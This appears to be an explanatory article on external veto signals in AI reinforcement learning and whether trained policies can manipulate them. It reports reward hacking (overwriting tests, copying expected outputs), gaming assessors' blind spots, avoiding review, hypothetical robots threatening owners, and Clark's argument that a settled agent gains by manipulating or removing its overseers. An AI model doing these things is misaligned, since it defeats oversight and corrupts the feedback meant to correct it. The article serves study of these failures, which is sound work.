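# External veto signals in AI training and whether the trained system can manipulate them

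## What an external veto is and how it changes learning

In AI training, an external veto is a decision by an outside assessor to cancel, reduce or override the reward that a behaviour would otherwise earn. The assessor may be a person, an organisation or a separate model. Its judgement of what the system did changes what the system learns.

Developers use vetoes because rewards are hard to specify. A language model in training can earn a coding reward by solving the problem, or by redefining the function that runs the tests so that every test passes. Wong, Engels and Nanda observed the second behaviour in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). Earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend is usually called reward hacking. A program that the system can edit, or a report that it writes itself, offers little protection against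 this. Developers hope that a veto based on a judgement formed elsewhere will be harder to manipulate.

### How reward changes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system has a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions or, in a language model, words. After the policy acts, some process returns a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward behaviour more likely. In a task with many steps, the usual aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task.

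*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the system receives. Training responds only to the observed reward. A veto changes that number, and it helps to the extent that it brings the observed reward closer to the intended one.

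For language models, a common procedure compares several answers to the same question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a plain account of it. The model answers one prompt many times, an automatic checker marks each answer, and the trainer subtracts the average mark of the group from each individual mark. The result is the answer's advantage:

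advantage of answer *i* = reward of answer *i* − average reward of the group

For each answer, the algorithm then calculates the small change to the model's parameters that would make that answer more probable, and multiplies the change by the advantage. A positive advantage therefore raises the answer's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the size of the advantage determines how large the parameter change is. Some trainers leave the answer itself out of the average, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this only multiplies every advantage by the same constant.

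The procedure compares each answer's reward with the others in its group, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which all answers earn the same reward. It also applies the same advantage to every word of an answer. A veto on a long answer lowers the probability of its harmless parts along with the offending part, and the policy receives no explanation of what was wrong.

### What makes an assessor external

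An assessor is external if it is outside the policy and judges behaviour that it observes. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes external information from environmental information by its origin. For example, a person who falls ill after eating some berries has learned from the environment, while a person whose friend warned against the berries has learned from an external source. In this framework, an external source can observe the environment, the learner or the learner's decision process, and it can intervene in the reward, the learner's internal workings or the choice of action. Vetoes work mostly on the reward and sometimes on the choice of action.

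A human reviewer is external in this sense, and so is a second language model that grades the policy's answers, but a score that the policy assigns to its own answer is not. Some automated assessors, or monitors, are harder to categorize. For example, a probe is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The probe is outside the policy, but each training step can change the activations it reads.

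A policy may also be able to influence a veto that comes from outside it. Bignold and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning ordinarily treats everything outside the agent, including people, as part of its environment, so an agent could model a person as it models anything else there.

### The forms a veto can take

The simplest veto sets the reward of a flagged response to zero, so that the response counts as a failure.

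A penalty subtracts from the reward and can push it below the reward for a failure. *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking in generated code, uses the penalised reward R − λψ, where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they do not, ψ is a monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ at 2, a successful exploit receives −1 if the monitor scores it at 1. If the monitor scores it at 0.5, it receives 0, the same as if the assessor had zeroed it. Wong and colleagues also use a version with a threshold, which applies the full penalty above a certain score and none below it.

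Screening removes the flagged response from the training data, so the policy learns neither to repeat it nor to avoid it. Wong and colleagues compare screening with penalties experimentally.

Some training methods use labelled examples. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected conversations between a chatbot and simulated users, selected the best and worst by user feedback, and trained the model towards the best and away from the worst. A developer who trains this way can veto a conversation by moving it to the negative examples. Unlike screening, this trains the policy away from what it did in that conversation.

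In a task with many steps, the assessor can also end the episode. The policy keeps the points it has earned so far and forfeits the rest. The effect depends on what the policy would have earned by continuing. If it could have earned ten more points, it loses them. If the task subtracts a point for every second of delay, stopping early saves points, so the veto works as a reward.

Finally, an assessor can block an action before it happens. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a scheme in which the agent sends a supervisor a text description of a proposed action, the supervisor scores it, and the agent does nothing if the score is too low. Because the supervisor scores the action before it happens, the action cannot corrupt its own score. They consider the scheme impractical because a person must answer at every step,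 though people have blocked dangerous actions this way in small experiments. Blocking an action prevents its effects whether or not the policy learns from the refusal. For the policy to learn, the trainer must still turn the refusal into a reward or a training example.

### Four responses to one problem

Suppose a model answers a coding problem four times. Two answers fail and earn 0. One solves the problem honestly and earns 1. The fourth overwrites the tests and also earns 1. The group's average reward is 0.5. The table shows each answer's advantage when the assessor does nothing and when it vetoes the fourth answer in each of three ways.

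| Treatment of the exploit | Each failure | Honest success | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reward set to zero | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Penalty of 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Screening | −0.33 | +0.67 | no update |

Without a veto, training reinforces the exploit as much as the honest success. The same happens with any exploit the assessor misses, however strict the veto would have been. Uesato and colleagues warn that methods relying on explicit feedback to discourage tampering may fail if the policy finds a form of tampering that the evaluator does not detect.

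Setting the exploit's reward to zero gives it the same −0.25 as the other two failures. This discourages exploits less than it might seem, because on a problem the model cannot solve honestly, an exploit earns 0 if the assessor catches it and 1 if not, while an ordinary failure always earns 0. As long as the assessor misses some exploits, trying one has a higher expected reward than an ordinary failure.

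With a penalty of 2, a caught exploit scores lower than a failure, so attempting an exploit is worse on average than failing if detection is good enough. The penalty also lowers the group average to 0, so training no longer discourages the two failures. With a penalty of 4, the average falls to −0.5 and the failures get an advantage of +0.5, so training reinforces wrong answers simply for not being exploits.

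Under screening, the trainer drops the fourth answer and compares the rewards of the other three with their average, one third. This makes the honest success more likely and the failures less likely. The exploit becomes less likely only indirectly, as probability moves towards the honest success. If the group has no honest success, the remaining rewards are all 0 and the probabilities don't change.

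Vetoing an honest success by mistake does more harm than just missing an exploit. If the assessor wrongly zeroes the honest success and also overlooks the exploit, the exploit receives +0.75 and the honest success −0.25, so the policy learns the opposite of what the veto was meant to teach.

Even a correct and severe veto can have no effect. If all four answers overwrite the tests, and the assessor catches them all and subtracts the same amount from each, then every reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero. A fixed penalty can steer the policy only while the sampled answers still differ, which is a reason to apply it before an exploit becomes dominant.

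#### When the size of a penalty stops mattering

The table uses the plain difference from the average. The original version of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a source of bias because it gives different questions different weights in training. The division also affects vetoes because it erases the size of the reward gap. In a group of sixteen, a single success receives +3.75 whether its reward is 1.0 or 0.1 higher than that of the failures. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, drops the division in one training stage for this reason.

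With the four answers, a penalty of 2 gives the exploit an advantage of about −1.41 after the division. A penalty of 20 gives it −1.73, and no penalty can push it beyond that figure. The larger penalty also lowers the honest success from +1.41 to +0.66 and raises the two failures from 0 to +0.54. It therefore adds little pressure against the exploit and mostly narrows the gap between solving the problem and failing at it. A developer's report of a "strong" penalty is hard to interpret without knowing how the trainer scales rewards.

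### Vetoes on release and held-out assessments

The word "veto" can also mean the power of a safety team or an outside body to stop a company from releasing a finished model. A veto on release can keep a dangerous system away from users, but it doesn't change the policy, because it sends no training signal back.

A veto on reward can act far more often than a release decision, which gives a single yes or no for a whole model. In the coding runs of Wong and colleagues, the model produced 256 responses at each of 400 training steps, so a veto on reward could fall on any of 102,400 responses. If the developers respond to a refusal by retraining until they get a yes, the release decision begins to select among policies, but slowly and through the developers' choices.

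A held-out assessment measures the policy's behaviour, but its result never enters the reward. When the training reward rises and the held-out result falls, the policy has probably found a behaviour that earns reward but that the designers did not want. Wong and colleagues, for instance, scored a training run's outputs with judges that had played no part in the run. Keeping an assessment out of the reward removes the direct pressure on the policy to satisfy it, but the assessment can still miss harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran separate tests for flattery and toxicity, and these often failed to detect the harmful behaviour their chatbots had learned.

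Once developers reward a model for passing a previously held-out test, that test becomes part of training, and they need another held-out test to find out what the model has learned from the first.

### Origins: approval and tampering

Replacing a programmed reward with outside judgement is an older idea than modern language models. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) removed the environment's reward and had a person watch the agent and send positive or negative signals, for example by pressing a button. The agent fitted a model that predicted the person's signal for each possible action, then took the action with the highest prediction. It predicted only the immediate signal, on the assumption that the trainer had already considered long-term effects. It treated a signal of zero as no feedback, since the person might have left.

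In tests of the method on Tetris, agents trained by people cleared about 66 lines on average by the third game, while the best of four comparison methods cleared 5. People's advantage was speed, since the strongest automatic method cleared more than 586,000 lines when given thousands of games. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the approach to a more complex game, bowling. Nine people each trained an agent for fifteen minutes, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's own average score.

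A TAMER agent is an assessor model by design. It learns to predict what a particular person will approve of and acts on the prediction. In a follow-up, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) stress that the agent can keep using this model when the trainer is absent. This capability is convenient for teaching Tetris but worrying for a veto, because a system that can predict approval may also be able to predict what an assessor will overlook.

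TAMER assumes that a person's feedback depends only on the action being rated. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, rating each step from −50 to 50. The dog's behaviour followed a script. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group, and in the third round every group saw the same alright performance. Participants who had seen bad behaviour rated the first step of that round +9.8 on average. The same step averaged −18.3 from those who had seen alright behaviour and −10.8 from those who had seen good behaviour.

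People, in other words, judged the step against what they had come to expect. MacGlashan and colleagues built this into a learning method called COACH, which reads human feedback as an advantage: how much better or worse an action is than the policy's current behaviour. Subtracting a group average has a similar effect in today's language-model training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later carried COACH over to the game Minecraft. (An older method of the same name, which *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes, works differently: the person tells the agent in which direction to correct an action.)

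The dog experiment suggests that an assessor with a veto can pass or fail the same behaviour depending on what came before it, so a system that behaves badly at first may later be held to a lower standard. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that when an algorithm treats human feedback as a reward to maximise, the trainer must make sure the feedback contains no unforeseen exploits. In earlier work, agents went round in loops that kept earning them praise.

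Researchers who study reward tampering start from that problem and ask how a capable agent might interfere with the process that rewards it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish interference with the reward function, such as rewriting the program that computes the score, from interference with the information that the function receives about the world. They treat both as different from gaming a reward function without changing it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings and, without changing any program, gradually shifts the user's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

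All of this is feedback tampering in a broad sense, which means changing the assessor, its evidence or its signal so that the recorded judgement improves. A policy can also evade the assessor, leaving it and its signal unchanged but learning behaviour that is less likely to be flagged while the misconduct continues. An assessor on a separate computer, with its own records, is clearly better protected against a policy that would rewrite a score. It is much less clear that it is better protected against selective evidence, persuasion or a policy that has learned its blind spots. The question about external vetoes is therefore which of these methods fail when the assessor is outside the system.

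## Why an outside judgement might resist manipulation, and where that argument stops

A policy faces three obstacles to manipulating an assessor outside the system being trained. It can't edit the assessor, training can't calculate how each small change in an answer would affect the verdict, and the policy may have no information about who will judge it.

The first obstacle keeps the policy from rewriting its own score, and the second makes it harder to search for weaknesses in the assessor. If the assessor is a neural network and an attacker has a copy of it, one calculation gives the slope of its score with respect to every number in its input, and the attacker can follow the slope to an input that fools it. Nobody can do this calculation for a human reviewer. An attacker would need about a thousand extra verdicts to learn by trial how her verdict depends on each of a thousand features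 of an answer.

The third obstacle dilutes the reward for manipulation. Suppose five reviewers each have a different blind spot and the trainer picks one at random for every answer. A trick that fools only one of them gets approved a fifth of the time, while good work gets approved every time. The protection disappears if all five share the same blind spot, or if the policy can infer from the task which reviewer it will get.

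### Approval as a target

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the best-known version of this hope in 2014. Arbital's copy of his essay, *Approval directed agents*, describes a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating.

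An ordinary reward-seeking agent that wants high ratings over the coming year gains by making Hugh easier to please, because Hugh will then give higher ratings later. Arthur compares only the ratings of the actions in front of him, so making Hugh more pliable next month doesn't raise an action's rating today. Christiano contrasts Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises future reward. Like AIXI, a clever enough Arthur would learn that the ratings are whatever Hugh eventually types in, but he would not try to influence what Hugh types.

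Christiano also expects mistakes to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes lazy, and Hugh soon notices unless he has approved actions that hide the problem. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the error from anyone who might correct it.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a newer training method, has a similar structure. It optimises each action against a person's judgement of whether that action is generally good, and aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking (Filan, 2025, an interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind).

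These schemes remove a reason to change the assessor, but the assessor can still make mistakes. Christiano accepts that Hugh might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take such actions. He proposes making Arthur's internal reasoning steps subject to approval as well. In the Arbital text, he says that probably the most important open question is whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it.

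Approval can also be hard to fake in everyday life. People who pretend to be rich or accomplished often get found out and lose more standing than they gained. This deterrent works because other people revise their opinions. But in most training, the reward for an answer is final within minutes, so a discovery a month later doesn't change it. Someone who secretly rewards a robot whenever she notices it following a rule may therefore end up with a robot that tries to be noticed following rules.

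### Training needs only the verdict

Nobody can calculate gradients through a human assessor, but this second obstacle is weaker than it looks because the standard training method doesn't need those gradients.

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, and r(y) for the reward of that answer after any veto. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(y) r(y). Training needs the gradient of this sum, meaning its slope with respect to each of the policy's parameters, which is written ∇. For a given answer, the parameters affect its probability and leave its reward alone, so

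∇ expected reward = Σ ∇π(y) · r(y)

The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting this gives the policy-gradient identity:

∇ expected reward = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y) = average of [ r(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

The average runs over answers that the policy produces. The trainer can calculate ∇log π(y) because it has the policy, and it needs only one number per answer from the assessor. The calculation is the same whether that number comes from a program, a rival company or a person pressing a button. The advantage calculation for language models is this formula with the group's average reward subtracted from each answer's reward.

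Suppose a policy writes plain reports 90% of the time and polished ones 10% of the time. The assessor approves 60% of the plain reports and 80% of the polished ones, although the polished ones contain more errors. Let the policy have a single parameter, the log-odds of writing a polished report. The slope of the log-probability is then 0.9 for a polished report and −0.1 for a plain one, and the average is

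0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 × (−0.1) = +0.018

The result is positive, so training makes polished reports more common for as long as the assessor prefers them. The policy never needs to represent the assessor, or even to contain the information that one exists.

An outside position still makes an assessor slower and more expensive to optimise against, but does not prevent it. The estimate is noisy, so training needs many verdicts, and human verdicts are expensive. The policy must also produce a behaviour before training can reinforce it. In the coding runs of Wong and colleagues, which had 102,400 responses, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per response would have had roughly a 10% chance of appearing at all, while one with a one-in-a-thousand chance would have appeared about a hundred times.

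### The routes that remain

A policy may be able to influence an assessor that it cannot edit. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, analyse the case where a person supplies the reward directly by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down on a remote control. (Their later work on reward tampering replaced this report, but its chapter on human reward fits external vetoes closely.) In their model, the agent's action changes the world, the person observes part of the world and forms a judgement, and a signal carries that judgement back to the agent. The designer wants the agent to influence only the world, but its actions may also affect the person's observation, the judgement and the signal.

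The last link is the signal in transit, where an outside position protects best. Everitt and Hutter imagine a robot with a reward button on its head that learns to bang its head against a wall. The robot can learn this by trial and error, because the button is within reach and the first accidental bump earns a reward. Encryption and separate hardware can prevent such accidents, so a policy would need deliberate planning to tamper with the signal.

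A policy can also shape the evidence that the judge sees. Everitt and Hutter give a real example, in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover in a spot where it only looked to a human observer like it was grasping the object. The robot didn't need to understand human vision, because training reinforced the positions that earned approval. A language model that describes its own work to a reviewer is in a similar situation, since it selects what to mention.

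An agent can influence its assessor through anything from flattery to threats. In one of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, a household robot's owner rewards it with a remote control that responds only to his fingerprint and sends an encrypted signal. The robot takes his vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever he gives less than the maximum reward. The reward then no longer reflects his judgement, even though the channel is secure. Threats like this require the agent to predict how a particular person will respond, but milder influence can arise without such prediction. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect their users' emotions in ways that produce more likes. An algorithm could come to do this just by repeating whatever had earned likes before.

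Finally, a policy can find the mistakes an assessor makes reliably, without anyone having influenced her. If a reviewer never reads past the first page, problems will end up on the second. This is gaming rather than tampering, but it may be the most important way around a veto. Moving the assessor further away doesn't help, because she makes these mistakes even when her judgement is honest.

Selection alone can also favour outputs that exploit an assessor's consistent errors, even if the policy doesn't model the assessor. When assessors differ, modelling them makes these errors easier to exploit, because a policy that recognises its assessor can use that assessor's blind spot. Even this may not require deliberate reasoning. If legal questions always go to one assessor and medical questions to another, training can produce a different habit for each topic.

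Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause that event and the event increases its observed reward. They leave open whether using such opportunities takes advanced causal reasoning, and remark that competence often comes before comprehension. So a policy may be able to manipulate its assessor even if it is too simple to plan to.

Using a person as the source of reward solves some problems. The agent gains nothing by fooling its own sensors, since the person looks with her own eyes, and there is no reward program to get wrong. But Everitt and Hutter conclude that similar problems arise with the person. For an agent that maximises the reward signal, any history in which every reward is the maximum is optimal, regardless of how the rewards came about.

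They are more hopeful about a mixed arrangement in which a person keeps supplying data to a program that predicts the reward. Suppose the agent fools the program with false observations. If the person can still see that things are going badly, her next corrections lower the reward, and the agent must either do something useful or find a new deception. How much this helps depends on how fast the program learns and how easily the agent finds new deceptions.

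### Blocking one exploit at a time

A developer who discovers an exploit can veto it, but training then shifts probability to whichever remaining behaviour gets the most reward. If that behaviour is a close variant of the exploit that the assessor doesn't recognise, the policy settles on it. AI safety researchers call this the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem.

Suppose a model can honestly solve 40% of a set of coding problems, and three exploits each pass the tests every time: overwriting the test function, copying the expected outputs into the program, and making the program exit before the tests run. If each pass earns a reward of 1, honest work averages 0.4 and each exploit averages 1. If the assessor vetoes one or two of the exploits every time, a remaining exploit still earns 1. Honest work becomes the most rewarding option only when the assessor catches all three often enough to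 bring each one's average below 0.4. Longer tasks and more tools make more exploits possible, and nobody has a complete list in advance.

The problem gets worse when a program replaces the assessor. People are too slow to judge every answer, so developers often collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model, a separate network, to predict them. A set of 10,000 yes-or-no labels carries at most 10,000 bits of information about what people want, but the reward model can keep scoring the policy's answers for as long as the developer pays for computing. Each score carries information about the reward model, including its mistakes, and the training process cannot distinguish those mistakes from accurate predictions.

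The policy can always get more information by generating more answers and having them scored, but scoring those answers doesn't teach the reward model more about what people want, because that information has to come from people. Developers can train the reward model against the policy's latest exploits, so that both improve together, but people still have to decide whether ambiguous behaviour counts as an exploit.

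The number of bits each side receives doesn't determine which one prevails, because one label can have far more effect than one score if the reward model generalises well from it. A model that has seen a few examples of test tampering, and can already interpret ordinary language about cheating, may recognise many variants. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one. The asymmetry in bits is still a reason to expect trouble under enough optimisation, but it doesn't show how much is enough, and the amount may be large. Many failures also have a simpler cause, which is that the judgement is never used. A language model would answer no if asked whether it is acceptable to break into another company's server to find the answers, but this can't help if nobody asks or if the answer never affects the reward.

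### What corrupted feedback cannot teach

A reward model with a few errors is still informative, but if the errors can take any form, learning becomes impossible.

If the true reward in each situation is a number between 0 and 1, there could be a second world where every true reward is reversed, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. If corruption can turn any true reward into any observed one, the agent can observe exactly the same rewards in both worlds, and it then behaves the same way in both. At every step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so it averages one half per step across them. The same is true of every other agent, including one that acts at random. No learning method can do better in both worlds, because the agent cannot tell from its observations which one it is in.

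Real corruption is rarely this arbitrary, but Everitt and Hutter, citing earlier theorems, point out that even under strong assumptions a possibly corrupted reward signal often fits several very different accounts of what the person wants. Narrowing these down requires some restriction on the corruption, such as situations where the developer trusts the feedback, or several sources that report on the same situation. An external veto can be one of those sources, and it helps most when its errors differ from those of the main reward. Another remedy is decoupling, which collects feedback on a proposed action chosen independently of the action taken.

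Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne have argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for ways to corrupt its reward signal. They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience doesn't show whether reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent could find out by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the card brings reward, the agent has learned that it can get reward by controlling what the camera sees, and it has a reason to stop people from taking the card away.

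The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and plans rationally under uncertainty, including about when an experiment is worthwhile. It also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in preference for the first hypothesis and loses little by running the experiment. Finally, the agent's available actions must let it intervene in the reward, and it must be able to defeat people who try to stop it. Replacing the box with a human assessor does not change the argument's structure, because her verdict still has to reach the agent through something physical.

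The argument depends most on the assumption that the agent plans for future reward. Policy-gradient training strengthens behaviour that earned reward in the past, so the resulting policy may not plan for future reward. The argument is therefore about a type of agent that training might produce, whereas the search for standing errors requires only the training process.

### When the learner can steer the verdict

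For an agent that does plan, it matters whether its own actions can change what it will be told to value. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it, and defines two properties that would prevent such influence.

In one example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor. Becoming a banker is worth 10 points if banking turns out to be the child's proper career, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 point if medicine does. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer as final. Whether the child can manipulate the outcome depends on what it already believes about its parents.

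| What the child believes | If it asks the mother | If it asks the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | banker or doctor, equally likely | the same answer | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | banker or doctor, equally likely | banker or doctor, equally likely | unriggable but influenceable |
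| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | banker | doctor | riggable |

A process is unriggable if the expected reward function, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. In the third row it isn't, because the child picks its career by picking a parent. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function is a fact about the world and the agent's actions can only reveal it. Formally, there must be a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible world, such that for every history

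P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) · P(world | history)

with the sum taken over possible worlds. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The second row shows that the reverse fails. When the parents would disagree, asking one of them settles the matter one way and asking the other settles it the other way, so the answer can't be a fact about the world that the child merely discovers.

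An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and it earns a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it earns a point if its opponent wins instead. Either way, each colour has a 50% chance of being the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

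A riggable process can make an agent do worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point, whichever career is right. In the third row the child still asks her, because the child can earn 10 − 1 = 9 points that way and only one point after asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. They treated the mother's opinion as the correct one and deducted 0.1 points per move. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it gave each career even odds, so it went for the money and valued this plan at 4.9 points. It scored −0.1 under the correct reward, while an agent that acted on what the mother would say scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were separate coin tosses, the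 agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points but actually earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for the agent that relied on the mother.

The same applies if reviewers replace the parents. An agent that can choose its reviewer and knows that one is lenient controls the verdict. If unreviewed work receives a middling score, an agent that expects a bad review has a reason to avoid review. A developer can prevent both problems by assigning reviewers without regard to anything the agent does and by making review compulsory.

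Armstrong and colleagues propose a more general repair based on a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, forging the message achieves nothing, because the forgery contains no information about what would have happened in that case. However, the designers must define the counterfactual precisely and in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A live veto is such a process, so letting an assessor correct a system as it learns also gives the system something to influence.

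### Whether an agent gains by managing its overseers

An opportunity to influence an overseer matters more if the agent has a reason to use it. In *The Veto Variable*, a single-author preprint, Clark (2026) argues that an agent that is sure of its goal will usually have such a reason. Clark uses "veto" to mean people's standing power to change, limit, suspend or end an agent's goal, or the agent itself. This power is much broader than a training signal, although a veto on reward is one way to exercise it.

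Whatever its goal, an agent can gain by making a veto less likely. Let X be how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, v the probability of an intervention, and L the average loss when one happens. The agent then expects to achieve X − vL. If X is 100, v is 10% and L is 50, the possibility of a veto reduces what the agent expects to achieve by 5 points. An influence campaign that lowered v to 2% would recover 4 of those points, so it would be worthwhile if running it used up fewer than 4.

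Clark lists four responses to a veto: complying with it, becoming indispensable, influencing the people who hold it, and removing them. Which one an agent chooses depends on what each would require it to give up. The incentive to manipulate also weakens as manipulation succeeds. When v is 2%, the agent can recover only 1 more point, so a second campaign that required it to give up 2 points would leave it worse off.

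A benevolent goal doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to manipulate. An agent that aims at human welfare can't gain by destroying humanity, but it could still gain by ensuring that its overseers never use their power. Those overseers are a small part of the population. If a hundred people oversee a system that serves a million, and manipulation harms only the overseers, the harm falls on 0.01% of the people whose welfare the agent counts. Clark accepts that this reasoning fails under some theories of welfare, such as those that forbid manipulating even one overseer, or those on which everyone is worse off when the people in charge have lost their independence.

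The argument applies only to what Clark calls a settled agent, one that doesn't think being overruled could teach it anything about its goal or catch a mistake it was about to make. Clark says that researchers dispute how common settled goals are, and that nobody has tested whether real systems are settled about their own competence. He also cites Alex Turner, who proved some of the main theorems on power-seeking and cautions that trained policies don't optimise reward. Clark has therefore identified an incentive that some agents would have, but hasn't shown that current systems act on it.

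The off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, describes a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Only the person knows whether the action would benefit them. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The robot therefore prefers to wait, and manipulating the person would leave it worse off because it needs the information in their free decision.

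The result depends on how reliable the person is and how uncertain the robot is. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot should wait only if e is below 40%. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should wait only if the person errs less than 1% of the time. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting should defer when the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a person who never errs and does worse by deferring to anyone else, which puts it in Clark's settled case.

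Clark's argument and the off-switch game are compatible because they describe agents with different beliefs about whether an overseer can correct them. The practical question is which beliefs training produces. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives little reason to expect the cautious kind of agent, because it treats the recorded reward as a complete and certain measure of what the developer wants. A veto changes that reward but gives the policy no indication that the reward might be wrong.

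## How much the assessor must see and how often it may be wrong

A veto can prevent a policy from misbehaving, even if the policy is certain of its goal, as long as misbehaviour earns less on average than honest work. This depends on how much the assessor sees, how often its verdicts are right and how large the penalty is.

### When misbehaviour stops paying

Suppose an exploit earns a reward H and honest work earns a smaller reward A. The assessor looks at a share c of all answers, which is its coverage. Among those, it flags a share s of the exploits (its sensitivity) and a share f of the honest answers (its false-positive rate). Each flag subtracts a penalty P. The average rewards are then

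exploit: H − csP

honest work: A − cfP

and the exploit earns less than honest work when

c(s − f)P > H − A

The left side is the extra penalty for an exploit, and the right side is what the policy gains by cheating. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point weakens deterrence as much as raising the rate of missed exploits by one percentage point.

Let H = 3, A = 1, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05. Cheating gains 2 points, so with full coverage the penalty must exceed 2 / 0.85, or about 2.35. If the assessor checks one answer in ten, the penalty must exceed about 23.5.

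If the veto only sets the reward to zero, an exploit earns H(1 − cs) on average and honest work earns A(1 − cf). The exploit then loses when

c > (H − A) / (Hs − Af) = 2 / 2.65

so coverage must exceed about 75%. The developer has no larger penalty to make up for missed cases, and if sensitivity were below about 68%, even full coverage would not be enough.

Large, rare penalties make rewards noisier. At the two thresholds of 2.35 and 23.5, false positives lower the average reward for honest work by the same amount, from 1 to 0.88. But with 10% coverage, the whole loss falls on one honest answer in 200, which scores −22.5. The penalties on honest work then have about ten times the variance, so training needs more answers to average them out.

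A penalty can also be too large. A policy can often earn 0 by refusing the task. If the assessor never flags refusals, honest work beats refusing only if cfP is less than A. With 10% coverage, the penalty must therefore be between 23.5 and 200. A workable penalty exists only if f is below sA/H, which is 30% here. Increasing coverage doesn't change that limit.

The penalty must also reach the policy at full size, but GRPO prevents this by dividing by the standard deviation. In groups of two exploits and two honest answers, with 10% coverage and no false positives, the assessor catches neither exploit 83% of the time, and the two exploits' advantages then add up to +2. It catches one 16% of the time, and even an unlimited penalty then can't push the total below about −1.15. The average over all groups is about +1.45, so training keeps reinforcing the exploits however large the penalty is.

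*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar condition for a monitor that accuses an agent of deception and a separate verifier that rules on each accusation. The expected penalty from accusations the verifier upholds must exceed what the agent gains by deceiving. The monitor reads everything the agent did, so coverage is complete.

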